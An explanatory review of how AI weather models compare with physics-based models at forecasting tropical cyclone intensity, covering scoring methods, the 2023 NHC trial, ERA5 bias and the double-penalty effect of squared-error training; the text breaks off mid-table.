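# How well AI weather models forecast tropical cyclone intensity compared with physics-based models

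## How cyclone intensity is measured, forecast and scored

A tropical cyclone is a large rotating storm that forms over warm ocean and draws its energy from the water. Strong ones are called hurricanes in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, and typhoons in the western Pacific. *TCBench*, a benchmark for cyclone forecasts (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026), reports that tropical cyclones caused over $1.5 trillion in damage and more than 7,000 deaths in the United States alone between 1980 and 2024. Forecasts mainly predict a storm's track, meaning where its centre will go, and its intensity, meaning how strong it will be.

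For decades forecasters have relied on physics-based models, which solve the equations of motion, heat and moisture, to predict both a cyclone's track and its intensity. AI weather models, which arrived in the early 2020s, are neural networks that learn from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change, without solving those equations. They soon rivalled physics-based models on track, but intensity proved much harder. How far they have caught up on intensity depends on how it is measured, which physics-based model they are compared with, and how the comparison is scored.

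### Wind and pressure

The usual measure of intensity is the maximum sustained wind, the highest wind anywhere in the storm at 10 metres above an unobstructed surface. "Sustained" means averaged over a short period, and agencies disagree about the period. US agencies average over one minute and most others over ten, though China uses two minutes and India three. A shorter average catches more of the peaks, so the same storm gets a higher number in Miami than in Tokyo. Landsea, in *What does "maximum sustained wind" mean?*, puts the peak one-minute wind roughly 12% above the peak ten-minute wind. A typhoon of 100 knots (kt) by the ten-minute rule would then be one of about 112 kt by the American rule. (One knot is 1.85 km/h.)

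That 12% is only a rule of thumb. IBTrACS, the global collection of storm records, keeps each agency's winds as reported, without adjusting for the averaging period. NOAA's *International Best Track Archive for Climate Stewardship (IBTrACS) Technical Documentation* (2025) cautions that no simple conversion exists, because agencies also differ in their procedures and observations, and have changed both over time. Many studies avoid the problem by using only the American values, which cover every ocean basin, but they may still have to convert the model's wind. In *TCBench*, Gomez and colleagues divide the winds of AI models by 0.88 before scoring them, which raises every forecast by nearly 14% and considerably helps models that tend to make storms too weak.

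The other measure is minimum central pressure, the lowest sea-level air pressure in the storm, in hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm. In the Atlantic, the central pressure is typically about 20 hPa below that of the surroundings in a tropical storm and about 70 hPa below in a major hurricane. Agencies' pressure figures are easier to compare than their wind figures because pressure needs no averaging period and an instrument dropped into the eye can measure it directly, whereas the strongest wind may blow where there is no instrument. Coarse-resolution models also reproduce pressure better than wind, so a model can score reasonably well on pressure but poorly on wind.

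Public warnings mostly use wind. The categories in the National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* are based only on the one-minute wind. They leave out storm surge and flooding from rain, both of which can kill people in a hurricane of any category.

| Class | Maximum sustained wind, one-minute (kt) |
|---|---|
| Tropical depression | below 34 |
| Tropical storm | 34–63 |
| Category 1 hurricane | 64–82 |
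| Category 2 hurricane | 83–95 |
| Category 3 (major hurricane) | 96–112 |
| Category 4 (major hurricane) | 113–136 |
| Category 5 (major hurricane) | 137 and above |

Category 2 spans 13 kt and Category 3 spans 17 kt, so a forecast error of 15 kt, which is not unusual a few days ahead, will often put a storm in the wrong category.

### Why strength is harder to forecast than position

A cyclone drifts with the large-scale winds around it. Some of the simplest track models do little more than move the storm along with those winds, which they take from a global model. These steering winds extend over many hundreds of kilometres, so a fairly coarse model can represent them well.

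A cyclone's strength depends on its inner core, the ring of most violent winds around the eye, which is usually only tens of kilometres wide. The heat available in the ocean and the temperature of the air above limit how strong these winds can become. Most storms stay below that limit because wind shear, a change of wind with height, lets dry air into the storm, and the storm's own winds stir up cold water from below. The inner core and its surroundings affect each other, so a small error in estimating either can grow.

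A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and holds one value of each variable per cell, in effect an average. A ring of wind 40 km across spans twenty cells of a 2-km grid but fewer than two of a 28-km grid. On the coarse grid, averaging smooths out the peak wind, so the model's vortex is broader and weaker than the real one. The vortex can still move in the right direction, which is how a model can forecast a cyclone's track very well but its intensity badly.

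### What "physics-based" covers

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for the North Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, consults many models. They differ widely, so "AI beat the physics-based model" can mean several things.

Global models compute the weather of the whole planet. The two most relevant here are the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the American Global Forecast System (GFS). The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* gives their grid spacings as about 9 and 13 km. These spacings are fine enough to resolve the winds that steer a cyclone but marginal for its inner core.

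Regional hurricane models use a much finer grid around the storm than global models do. The current American one, the Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS), runs in two versions, each with an outer grid of about 6 km and an inner grid of about 2 km. Two older regional models, HWRF and HMON, have similarly fine inner grids. These physics-based models are built to forecast intensity, so they are a stronger comparison for AI models than ECMWF's global model, which is good at forecasting track. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in NHC's annual *Forecast Verification Report* that the ECMWF model had little to no intensity skill in the Atlantic over 2023–25. Beating it on intensity is therefore weak evidence that an AI model forecasts intensity well.

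Statistical models predict a storm's intensity from what past storms did in similar circumstances, without simulating the atmosphere. Statistical-dynamical models are a hybrid type that takes a description of the storm's surroundings from a global model and applies relationships fitted to past storms. The best known is SHIPS, the Statistical Hurricane Intensity Prediction Scheme, which uses a regression equation to predict wind speed from shear, ocean heat, the storm's recent trend and other predictors. Intensity forecasting therefore relied on learning from past storms long before neural weather models existed.

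Consensus aids combine the forecasts of several models, whose errors partly cancel. The National Hurricane Center's (NHC) IVCN is an unweighted average of whichever intensity models are available. HCCA, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach, weights its members by past performance and tries to correct their biases. These aids are often more accurate than any single member. They are also no longer a purely physics-based benchmark, since by June 2026 NHC listed Google DeepMind's cyclone model among the members of IVCN.

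Many centres also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same storm from slightly different starting points or with slightly different model settings. The spread among these forecasts, called members, gives an idea of the uncertainty. Verification tables often show only the ensemble mean, which can be an intensity that no member predicted. For example, if half the members have a storm at 60 kt and half at 120 kt, the mean is 90 kt.

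### How an AI weather model makes a forecast

Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. For each hour, ECMWF takes a short forecast from a physics-based model and corrects it with observations from that time. This gives a complete map of wind, pressure, temperature and humidity on a grid of about 31 km, though people generally use a version with a spacing of a quarter of a degree, about 28 km.

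During training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one time, such as noon on a day in 1995, and predicts the state six hours later. The training program compares the prediction with ERA5 for that hour, usually by averaging the squared differences over the globe, and adjusts the network's internal weights to make the difference a little smaller. It repeats this for every date in the training period, many times over. A common training period, 1979 to 2018, contains about 58,000 six-hour steps.

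To make a forecast, the trained network starts from an analysis, which is the best estimate of the current atmosphere. A physics-based system produces this analysis by combining new observations with its own latest short forecast. The network advances the state by six hours and uses each output as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes twenty steps. Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025), in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*, note that this takes minutes on fairly cheap hardware, whereas a conventional model often needs thousands of processor-hours. The network still depends on physics-based modelling for both its training data and its starting state.

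ERA5's storms are weaker than real ones, especially in wind, so a network that imitated ERA5 perfectly would still forecast storms that are too weak. Most of these networks also forecast only the atmosphere, not the ocean that supplies the cyclone's energy.

A weather model outputs a set of global maps with no cyclone marked on them. A separate program called a tracker must find the storm and read off its lowest pressure and highest wind. Gomez and colleagues cite a comparison of four trackers on ERA5 that found appreciable differences between them. If a tracker loses a weak storm, there is no forecast to score.

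### Errors, bias and skill

The error in an intensity forecast is the forecast intensity minus the observed intensity at a given lead time (the time between the start of the forecast and the moment it is for). Suppose four forecasts have errors of −20, −10, +10 and −20 kt. Their average, −10 kt, is the bias, and the minus sign means that the model makes storms too weak on average. The mean absolute error, which ignores the signs, is 15 kt. Both measures are necessary because a model that is 15 kt too high on one storm and 15 kt too low on the next has zero bias, even though each forecast is off by 15 kt. Some studies report the root mean square error instead of the mean absolute error. It squares the errors before averaging them, which gives more weight to large errors.

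An average error says little without some idea of how hard the storms were. NHC therefore also computes skill, which compares the error with that of a deliberately simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for intensity is Decay-SHIFOR, a statistical model that uses only climatology (what storms at that place and season usually do) and persistence (what this storm has been doing lately). It then weakens the storm if its expected path crosses land. If the baseline misses by 20 kt on average and a model by 15 kt, the model's skill is 100 × (20 − 15) / 20 = 25%. A model that misses by 20 kt has zero skill, and one that misses by 25 kt has −25%. In a season when storms are harder to predict, the baseline might miss by 30 kt and the first model by 18 kt. That model's skill would rise to 40% even though its error had grown from 15 to 18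 kt.

Decay-SHIFOR's errors seem to measure forecast difficulty reasonably well over whole seasons. Cangialosi and colleagues cite an unpublished NHC study of 1990–2009 in which these errors explained 50 to 69% of the year-to-year variance in the official intensity errors. They consider the measure less useful for small samples, such as a single storm.

Average errors can also hide poor forecasts of the cases that matter most for warnings. Rapid intensification is a rise in maximum sustained wind of at least 30 kt within 24 hours, enough to turn a strong tropical storm into a category 2 hurricane. Only about one 24-hour change in twenty is that large, so a model can miss every case and still have a reasonably low mean error. Forecasters therefore score rapid intensification separately, as a yes-or-no question. If ten episodes occur and a model forecasts four of them, plus two that don't occur,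 its probability of detection is 4 out of 10. Its critical success index, which divides the hits by all the episodes that were forecast, observed or both, is 4 out of 12, or 0.33. Neither score counts correct forecasts of "no rapid intensification", which are so common that they would make any model look good.

### The same storms for every model

Storms differ so much in difficulty that two models' average errors are comparable only if they come from the same set of forecasts. For example, model A might have a mean error of 8 kt on 50 easy forecasts and 16 kt on 50 hard ones, which gives an overall average of 12 kt. If model B makes only the 50 easy forecasts and has a mean error of 9 kt, its overall average is lower than A's, even though A is more accurate on average on the forecasts they share.

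In a homogeneous comparison, every model is scored on the same cases. Cangialosi and colleagues publish only homogeneous comparisons, which makes their samples smaller. Their 2025 comparison omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because Google DeepMind's model was not available early in the season. In *TCBench*, Gomez and colleagues instead score each model on every storm it forecast, because with many models, the one with the fewest forecasts would otherwise limit the sample for all of them. This is reasonable for a public leaderboard, but small differences between models may be due to the storms each one was scored on.

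### Early and late guidance

NHC publishes the official forecast for its 12:00 UTC cycle at 15:00, but the GFS run that starts from the 12:00 analysis doesn't finish until about 16:00. Forecasters therefore call the GFS a "late model" and use its 06:00 run, adjusted to the present.

The adjustment shifts the old run so that its six-hour forecast matches the storm's observed position and intensity at 12:00. Suppose the 06:00 run forecast winds of 80 kt at 12:00 and 100 kt a day later, but the observed wind at 12:00 is 90 kt. The simplest form of the method adds 10 kt to every forecast wind, so the adjusted forecast starts at 90 kt and reaches 110 kt. NHC calls the result an interpolated model and counts it as early guidance. The names of these models in NHC tables usually end in I. For example, GFSI is the shifted GFS, and HFAI is the shifted version A of HAFS.

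The shift has a large effect on how AI models score. A model whose storms are 30 kt too weak from the first hour will have very large errors in its raw output. After the shift, it starts from the right intensity, so its score depends mainly on whether it strengthens or weakens the storm by the right amount. Errors from raw and shifted output are therefore different quantities, even for the same model and storm.

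### How good is the "truth"?

The observed intensity in all these calculations comes from the best track, an agency's after-the-fact record of a storm's position and strength every six hours. After each storm, one NHC specialist gathers all the data, including some that arrived too late for the forecasters, and drafts a history for colleagues to review. The result is a deliberately smoothed judgement. Landsea and Franklin (2013), in *How 'Good' are the Best Tracks?*, explain that it typically leaves out fluctuations shorter than about a day and gives wind speed in steps of 5 kt.

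The quality of a best track depends above all on whether aircraft flew into the storm. In 2025 NOAA crews flew 63 missions and US Air Force crews flew 77, according to Local 10's *New research reveals how hurricane hunters improve forecasts before and after landfall* (2026). The crews drop instruments through the storm's core and scan it with radar. Landsea and Franklin report that even in the Atlantic only about 30% of best-track times have aircraft data, mostly for storms near land, and in the northeast Pacific about 5% do. Routine flights in the western North Pacific ended in 1987, and the remaining basins have none. Where aircraft don't fly, analysts estimate the wind mainly from satellite images, often by the Dvorak technique, which infers a storm's strength from its cloud pattern.

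Landsea and Franklin asked the eleven people who made or supervised NHC's best tracks in 2010 to estimate their own average error. For wind, the answers averaged about 12 kt for tropical storms and 14 kt for major hurricanes with satellite data alone, and about 8 and 11 kt with aircraft data as well. Aircraft data reduced the estimated error in central pressure proportionally more, from 10 hPa to about 3 hPa in major hurricanes. These are opinions from a small group, and Landsea and Franklin call them "ball-park" figures. But an independent study that checked satellite estimates against aircraft measurements found wind errors of 10 to 12 kt, close to the satellite-only figures. For the years since 2000, NOAA gives a rough uncertainty of ±7 kt in the North Atlantic and ±10 kt in every other basin it rates.

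Uncertainties of this size are as large as some of the forecast errors measured against the best track. NHC's official 24-hour intensity forecasts for the Atlantic differed from the best track by 7.3 kt on average in 2020–24. That is less than the estimated error of a satellite-only best track, probably in part because the forecasts and the best track use the same satellite estimates and so share their errors. Random errors in the best track mostly average out over hundreds of forecasts, but a systematic error, such as consistently rating a certain kind of storm too low, does not, and it favours any model with the same bias. The risk of such bias is greatest in basins without aircraft observations and in the most recent seasons, for which scores often use provisional tracks that agencies may still revise more than a year after the storm.

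## The 2023 trial of four AI models, and why their storms were too weak

*Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first studies to evaluate AI weather models with NHC's own scoring procedure. It covered the 2023 season and tested four models with publicly available code: NVIDIA's FourCastNet v1 and its successor FourCastNet v2-small, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Most of them matched the best physics-based models on track, but all four did worse on intensity than a baseline that uses only climatology and persistence. Although these models are now old, the causes of their poor intensity forecasts explain a good deal about how later models work.

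### How the trial worked

From May to November 2023, the four models made a forecast every six hours, starting from the American GFS analysis. None of them was trained on data from 2023. DeMaria and colleagues compared the first seven days of each forecast with the best tracks for every northern hemisphere basin. They included weak depressions, which some earlier studies had left out, and had more than 1,200 forecasts in total.

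The researchers used the same tracker for all four models. It followed the strongest circulation at the 850-hPa level, roughly 1.5 km up, and took the highest 10-metre wind within 300 km of the centre as the storm's intensity. A crude tracker could make storms look weak, so they also ran theirs on GFS output. The errors were nearly identical to those from the GFS's own, more elaborate tracker.

The trial excluded three forecasts, all by FourCastNet v1, in which winds passed 500 kt. In the two for Typhoon Mawar, a tiny spurious vortex appeared east of the storm about four days into the forecast and grew until the impossible winds covered several thousand kilometres. Any forecaster would have spotted these errors at once, so excluding the three cases seems fair. The other three models produced no such errors.

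### Good tracks, weak storms

From day four onwards, GraphCast had the smallest track errors in the raw comparison, up to 13% below those of the ECMWF model, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The AI models' intensity forecasts started with the same error as the GFS because they used its analysis. ECMWF's storms were roughly 20 kt too weak throughout the forecast, but within 12 hours the AI models' storms were even weaker. The AI models' errors kept rising quickly, then levelled off at about 40 kt after day three. With an error that large, a major hurricane of 100 kt is forecast as a tropical storm of 60 kt. The bias was nearly as large as the mean absolute error, so almost every forecast was too low.

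The models usually kept the storm in the forecast but lost its intense core. A week ahead, Pangu-Weather still had a vortex that the tracker could follow in more than 98% of cases, and the figure for the other three was nearly always at least 90%. Hurricane Dora, for example, stayed at 115 kt for 24 hours in August 2023 as it passed south of Hawaii. In Pangu-Weather's forecast for those 24 hours, the winds near the centre dropped rapidly and the ring of strongest wind moved outwards. The same happened in its forecast for Hurricane Lee, which actually stayed at 100 to 105 kt.

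These errors are in the models' raw output. DeMaria and colleagues also scored the forecasts as early guidance, shifted to match each storm's observed intensity, over five days in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. This reduced the errors considerably, but the forecasts were still too weak on average, because the shift corrects only the weakness present at six hours and the storms in the AI models kept losing strength after that.

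Even with this help, none of the four had any skill. Pangu-Weather was the best of them, significantly so from day three, but its errors were still larger than the baseline's. The regional hurricane models HWRF and HMON, and statistical-dynamical models such as SHIPS, were far ahead. (HAFS came into service too late in the season for the comparison.)

### What the models added to a consensus

A poor model can still improve a consensus if its errors differ from those of the other members. When DeMaria and colleagues added all four AI models to a consensus of six conventional ones, the five-day track error fell by 11%. NHC's five-day track forecasts had been improving by about 2% a year since 2001, so the gain equaled more than five years of improvement at that rate.

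Adding any one of the AI models to a five-member consensus had a roughly neutral effect on intensity forecasts, with slight improvements at some of the longer lead times, none of them statistically significant. Adding all four at once made the consensus worse at every lead time, and significantly worse from 12 to 60 hours. Part of the difference comes from the AI models' share of the average. In an unweighted consensus, one model added to five has a sixth of the weight, while four have four ninths. If the original five had no bias and each AI model's forecasts were 18 kt too weak, the consensus would be 3 kt too weak with one AI model and 8 kt too weak with four. The neutral result for a single AI model is therefore little evidence that its intensity forecasts were useful.

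The four AI models' intensity forecasts were also too similar, differing from one another by less than half as much as those of four conventional models. A forecaster would have been wrong to take this agreement as a reason for confidence.

### The training data already had weak storms

The starting analysis cannot explain much of the weakness, because the GFS began from the same analysis and its bias hardly changed as the forecast went on. In the journal version of the study, DeMaria, Franklin, Chirokova and their co-authors also started the AI models from ECMWF's analysis. The track forecasts improved significantly, but the intensity forecasts barely did.

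A more plausible cause is ERA5, on which all four models trained. Gomez and colleagues point out that its winds are grid-cell averages, whereas a best track gives the highest wind at any single point. *Evaluation on the applicability of ERA5 reanalysis dataset to tropical cyclones* (Han, Yue and colleagues, 2022) compared ERA5 with the Chinese best track, which uses two-minute winds, for 16 storms that affected Shanghai between 2007 and 2019. The table gives the median errors in ERA5, with wind converted to knots.

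| Class in the Chinese best track | Observed wind (kt) | ERA5 wind error (kt) | ERA5 pressure error (hPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical storm | 33–47 | −7 | +2 |
| Strong tropical storm | 48–63 | −13 | +6 |
| Typhoon | 64–80 | −22 | +8 |
| Strong typhoon | 81–99 | −42 | +28 |
| Super typhoon | above 99 | −63 | +49 |

The stronger the storm, the more ERA5 underestimates its intensity. The highest wind speed in ERA5 for any of these storms at any time was 71 kt, equivalent to a category 1 hurricane.

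Sixteen storms near one city are a small sample, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the general pattern does. Han, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Improvements in Tropical Cyclone Representation in JRA-3Q over ERA5*, found that ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds globally and misses the lowest central pressures. JRA-3Q, a Japanese reconstruction, comes closer to the observed range of intensities even though its grid is coarser (0.375 degrees against ERA5's 0.25). A tracking program also found 90% of the recorded cyclones of 1979–2024 in JRA-3Q, compared with 78% in ERA5.

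So the grid can't fully explain ERA5's weak storms. Han, Ullrich and colleagues attribute JRA-3Q's advantage partly to smaller errors in the underlying physics-based model and partly to bogussing. Where a storm record exists, JRA-3Q builds an artificial vortex with the recorded central pressure and treats it as observations. ERA5 uses storm records only for the years before 1979, and then only as a single pressure reading at the centre, so it uses none for the years that most AI models train on.

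Weak training data would explain a sudden drop at the start of a forecast, as the network weakens the storm in the GFS analysis to a strength typical of ERA5. It does not explain why the storms kept weakening for about three days afterward, or why their bias soon exceeded that of the ECMWF model, whose storms are also too weak.

### Why squared error rewards a blurred forecast

The remaining cause is how training scores a forecast. Suppose a small storm with a 100-kt wind will pass over one of four grid cells, and the wind in the other three will be 20 kt. Given the starting data, the storm is equally likely to hit any of the four. Training favours the forecast whose total squared error over the four cells is smallest on average.

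The best forecast by this measure is the average outcome in each cell, which is (100 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 40 kt. Its total squared error is 60² + 3 × 20² = 4,800 wherever the storm goes. A sharp forecast, with 100 kt in one cell and 20 kt in the rest, has no error if it puts the storm in the right cell. If it puts the storm in the wrong cell, it is 80 kt too high there and 80 kt too low in the storm's actual cell, for a total squared error of 80² + 80² = 12,800. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A sharp forecast placed at random is wrong three times out of four, so its expected squared error is 9,600.

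| Forecast | Expected total squared error |
|---|---|
| 40 kt in all four cells | 4,800 |
| 20 kt in all four cells (no storm at all) | 6,400 |
| 100 kt in one cell chosen at random, 20 kt in the others | 9,600 |

Training penalises the network less for leaving out the storm than for forecasting it at full strength in a random place. It therefore pushes the network towards forecasting 40 kt in all four cells, a wind speed that none of them will actually have.

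How much blurring pays depends on how uncertain the position is. If one cell had a 70% chance of the storm and the others 10% each, the best forecast would be 76 kt in the favoured cell and 28 kt in the rest. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give the general rule. Let the real variations in some quantity have a standard deviation of 1, let the forecast variations have a standard deviation of σ, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. The expected squared error is then

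σ² + 1 − 2ρσ

and it is smallest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, the best-scoring forecast has only 60% of the real variation, at a cost of 0.64. A forecast with the full variation costs 0.80.

This explains why the same model can forecast a storm's track well but make the storm too weak. Broad features such as steering winds are predictable for days, so their correlation stays high and they keep their strength. Fine features such as a hurricane's core become unpredictable much sooner, so the model increasingly flattens them as the forecast goes on. Subich and colleagues found that in GraphCast's five-day forecasts, features with a wavelength of about 1,250 km had already lost a quarter of their energy, although the model's grid cells are only 28 km wide.

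DeMaria and colleagues tested whether position errors alone could weaken a storm. They took an idealised vortex in which the wind rises steadily from the centre to a peak of 53.3 kt at 40 km, then falls off gradually. They moved it by 15 km, about the amount by which the AI models' track error grew every six hours. They then found the peak wind and radius that minimised the squared difference between the moved vortex and the original, and repeated this procedure 28 times to imitate a seven-day forecast. The vortex became steadily weaker and wider. By day five, its strongest winds were about twice as far from the centre, and its final strength was close to that of the storms in the AI forecasts.

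The storms in the real AI forecasts weakened faster than this vortex during the first day, so ERA5 may also have contributed, but the test is too simple to show how much each cause mattered. In *Evaluating Global Machine Learning Models for Tropical Cyclone Dynamics and Thermodynamics*, Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana found the same weakness in all five ocean basins they examined, but they also leave that question open.

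### Changing the training

Better evidence comes from retraining a model and altering one thing at a time. Subich and colleagues changed only the way training scores a forecast. In the notation above, squared error splits into two parts:

(σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

The left part penalizes variations of the wrong size, and the right part penalizes variations in the wrong place. Because σ multiplies the right part, a network can reduce the penalty for misplaced storms by making all its storms weaker. Subich and colleagues replaced that σ with the larger of σ² and 1, and applied the new formula separately to features of each size. With a correlation of 0.6, the penalty is now 0.96 for a forecast at 60% strength and still 0.80 for one at full strength, so weakening the forecast no longer reduces the penalty.

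They briefly trained GraphCast further with this score, using the same ECMWF analyses as in its original fine-tuning. On the storms of June to September 2022, the original GraphCast had a weak bias that grew with lead time. In the retrained version the bias no longer grew, and the track forecasts were as accurate as before. The new score removed the blurring, but the storms were still only as strong as those in ECMWF's analyses, which are weaker than those in the best tracks.

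A later experiment narrows down when squared error does its damage. Many AI models go through a final stage of training called rollout, in which the network runs several steps in a row and the program scores the whole sequence. Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, trained three versions of AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, all with squared error:

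- The version trained on ERA5 alone, one six-hour step at a time, made storms clearly too weak from 12 hours onwards.
- Further training on ECMWF's operational analyses, with rollout up to 72 hours, improved the tracks a great deal but left storms far too weak.
- The same further training without rollout kept most of the improvement in track. Its central pressures were about as accurate as those of ECMWF's physics-based model, and more accurate beyond 36 hours.

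For Cyclone Mocha in the Bay of Bengal in May 2023, the observed pressure was 944 hPa. Four days ahead, the version without rollout forecast 946 hPa, ECMWF's physics-based model 959 hPa and the version with rollout 971 hPa.

This fits the four-cell example. A storm's position is nearly certain six hours ahead, so blurring the forecast lowers the squared error only a little, but three days ahead it lowers it a lot. Squared error alone therefore weakens forecast storms less than the idealised vortex suggests, and it weakens them most when training also requires accuracy several days ahead. However, a model trained without rollout scores worse on the general weather pattern at longer lead times. The comparison also uses pressure, which coarse models handle better than wind, and it is with a global model rather than a regional hurricane model.

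### What each remedy can fix

More accurate training data and a better training objective solve different problems. Suppose that in the four-cell example the real storm has winds of 100 kt, but the training data show only 60 kt, with 20 kt elsewhere. Squared-error training on those data gives a forecast of (60 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 30 kt. Correcting the data raises this only to 40 kt, because the network still can't predict which cell the storm will be in.

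A network trained with a probabilistic objective no longer scores better by blurring its forecast. It produces an ensemble, and training scores all the members together, commonly with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a single cell, the CRPS is the members' average distance from the outcome minus half their average distance from one another, and lower is better. If every member forecasts 40 kt everywhere, the expected score in each cell is 30. If a quarter of the members put a full-strength storm in each cell, the expected score is 15. Spreading sharp storms over the possible positions therefore gives the best score, but the storms will be only as strong as those in the training data.

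| Training objective | Peak wind if the data show 60 kt | Peak wind if the data show 100 kt |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, single forecast | 30 kt | 40 kt |
| Probabilistic, each ensemble member | 60 kt | 100 kt |

The bottom row holds only if forecasters read the peak wind from each member separately, because averaging the members' maps first would bring back the blur.

A finer analysis can supply part of the storm strength missing from the training target, and records of observed storms can supply more. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that is learned from past errors and applied after the forecast is made. Later systems addressed both problems. WeatherNext Cyclones, for example, combines training on historical storm records with large ensembles of possible outcomes, according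 to the *Nature* abstract quoted by Human Progress.

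## Fifty cyclones in five ocean basins, and typhoons in the western Pacific

The 2023 trial covered a single season in the northern hemisphere. Two studies from 2025 tested the same generation of AI models in other ways. Sahu and colleagues ran four models on fifty storms from five ocean basins and examined the structure of the forecast storms. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of AI and NWP Models in Operational Severe Weather Forecasting*, followed Pangu-Weather through a typhoon season at a Chinese forecasting office and started its forecasts from different analyses. In both studies, the models forecast tracks accurately but made the storms far too weak. The studies also help show how far errors from different basins can be used to judge a model.

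### Ten storms from each basin

Sahu and colleagues used GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet v2 and Microsoft's Aurora to make 96-hour forecasts of fifty cyclones from 2022, ten each from the North Indian Ocean, the South Indian Ocean, the western North Pacific, the eastern Pacific and the Atlantic. They left out tracks shorter than four days and picked at random from the rest, except in the North Indian Ocean, where only ten storms were available.

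The physics-based models were the American GFS, ECMWF's IFS and the UK Met Office's Unified Model. Their forecasts came from an international archive, and Sahu and colleagues converted them all to the AI models' quarter-degree grid. This probably handicapped the physics-based models. The archive stores GFS output at half a degree, about 55 km, far coarser than the model's own grid.

The AI models' track forecasts had an average error of less than 200 km at 96 hours and were generally more accurate than those of the physics-based models. The main exception was GraphCast in the western Pacific, where it did about as badly as the three physics-based models. Sahu and colleagues attribute this largely to one storm, Meari, which curved back in a way these models failed to predict.

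The order reversed for wind, with the AI models making larger errors than the physics-based models and forecasting storms that were too weak in all five basins. Every model's error grew with lead time. At 72 hours, the GFS's average error was about 10 to 19 kt in some basins, while the AI models' errors reached 29 to 35 kt.

The gap was smaller for pressure. Sahu and colleagues centred maps on each North Indian storm at its peak, then averaged them across storms. The table gives the lowest pressure in each average map.

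| Model or dataset | Central pressure, North Indian average (hPa) |
|---|---|
| GFS | 982 |
| ERA5 | 988 |
| IFS | 992 |
| Aurora, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather | about 992 |
| Unified Model | 996 |
| FourCastNet v2 | 996 |

Three of the AI models therefore produced storms about as deep as those in ECMWF's model, and deeper than those in the Met Office's. Only the GFS produced clearly stronger storms, and it also produced the strongest storms of any forecast model in the other basins.

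### The right structure, but too weak

When a model underestimates a storm's intensity, it might get the whole circulation right and miss only the narrow peak in the wind, or it might make the entire storm too weak. Sahu and colleagues looked at several other features of the storms to see which was happening.

One was vorticity, a measure of how fast the air spins locally. The surrounding winds carry vorticity along, a process called advection, and a cyclone tends to move towards the side where advection is increasing the spin. The AI models reproduced the pattern of this advection around the storm, which helps explain their accurate track forecasts. The advection was weaker than in ERA5 or the GFS, with Aurora's the strongest of the four and FourCastNet v2's the weakest. The IFS and the Unified Model also had weak advection, so the weakness isn't peculiar to AI models.

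A cyclone's warm core forms when water vapour condenses in the rising air near the centre and heats it. Warm air is lighter, so the surface pressure falls, and the pressure difference drives the winds. Sahu and colleagues measured the warm core by subtracting the average temperature of a 10-by-10-degree box around the storm from the temperature at each point. In the North Indian storms, the AI models had a warm core of 2 to 3°C, compared with 3 to 4°C in ERA5 and more than 4°C in the GFS. The low-level inflow of air, which feeds the rising motion, was also too weak in the AI forecasts.

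So the whole storm was weak in a fairly consistent way, with weak inflow, a weak warm core, a shallow pressure minimum and weak winds. In every model, lower pressure went with stronger wind, as it should. Sahu and colleagues conclude that the networks learned how the fields relate to one another without having those relations programmed into them.

That conclusion may be too generous. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) compared Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's model and a Chinese regional model over the western North Pacific, and Pangu-Weather was the worst of the three at reproducing the relation between horizontal winds and the pressure pattern. The two findings are compatible, since a network can learn that deep storms have strong winds without getting the balance between wind and pressure exactly right across a region. But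 a plausible-looking storm is weak evidence that a model has learned the physics. As its title suggests, the typhoon study also qualifies the good track results, because the average error can hide failures on storms that turn abruptly.

Aurora did best of the four AI models on these structural tests. Sahu and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained on six datasets, including climate simulations and operational forecasts from ECMWF and the GFS, as well as ERA5. That is plausible, given how weak ERA5's storms are, but Aurora also has a different network design from the other three, and the study did not test the two differences separately.

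### Pangu-Weather in a forecasting office

The Guangdong Meteorological Observatory in southern China has run Pangu-Weather operationally since May 2023. Shi and colleagues evaluated its forecasts for 13 storms from May to October that year: Mawar, Guchol, Talim, Doksuri, Khanun, Lan, Saola, Damrey, Haikui, Kirogi, Yun-yeung, Bolaven and Sanba. They left out two others because network and server failures had destroyed the data. Seven of the 13 were super typhoons on the Chinese scale, meaning their winds reached at least 51 m/s (99 kt).

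The observatory made forecasts twice a day. Shi and colleagues defined a storm's intensity as the highest 10-metre wind within 500 km of its centre. They compared this with the China Meteorological Administration's real-time estimates, which forecasters make while the storm is still active, rather than with a reviewed best track.

They ran Pangu-Weather from three starting states: ECMWF's operational analysis, the GFS analysis and ERA5. The ERA5 version is for research only, because ERA5 isn't available in time for a real forecast. The network and its weights stayed the same, so any systematic difference between the three versions should come from the starting state. The first table gives the mean track error in kilometres.

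| Forecast | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | 59 | 100 | 153 | 214 | 314 |
| ECMWF's IFS | 50 | 96 | 150 | 224 | 325 |
| Pangu-Weather from GFS analysis | 73 | 108 | 160 | 247 | 362 |
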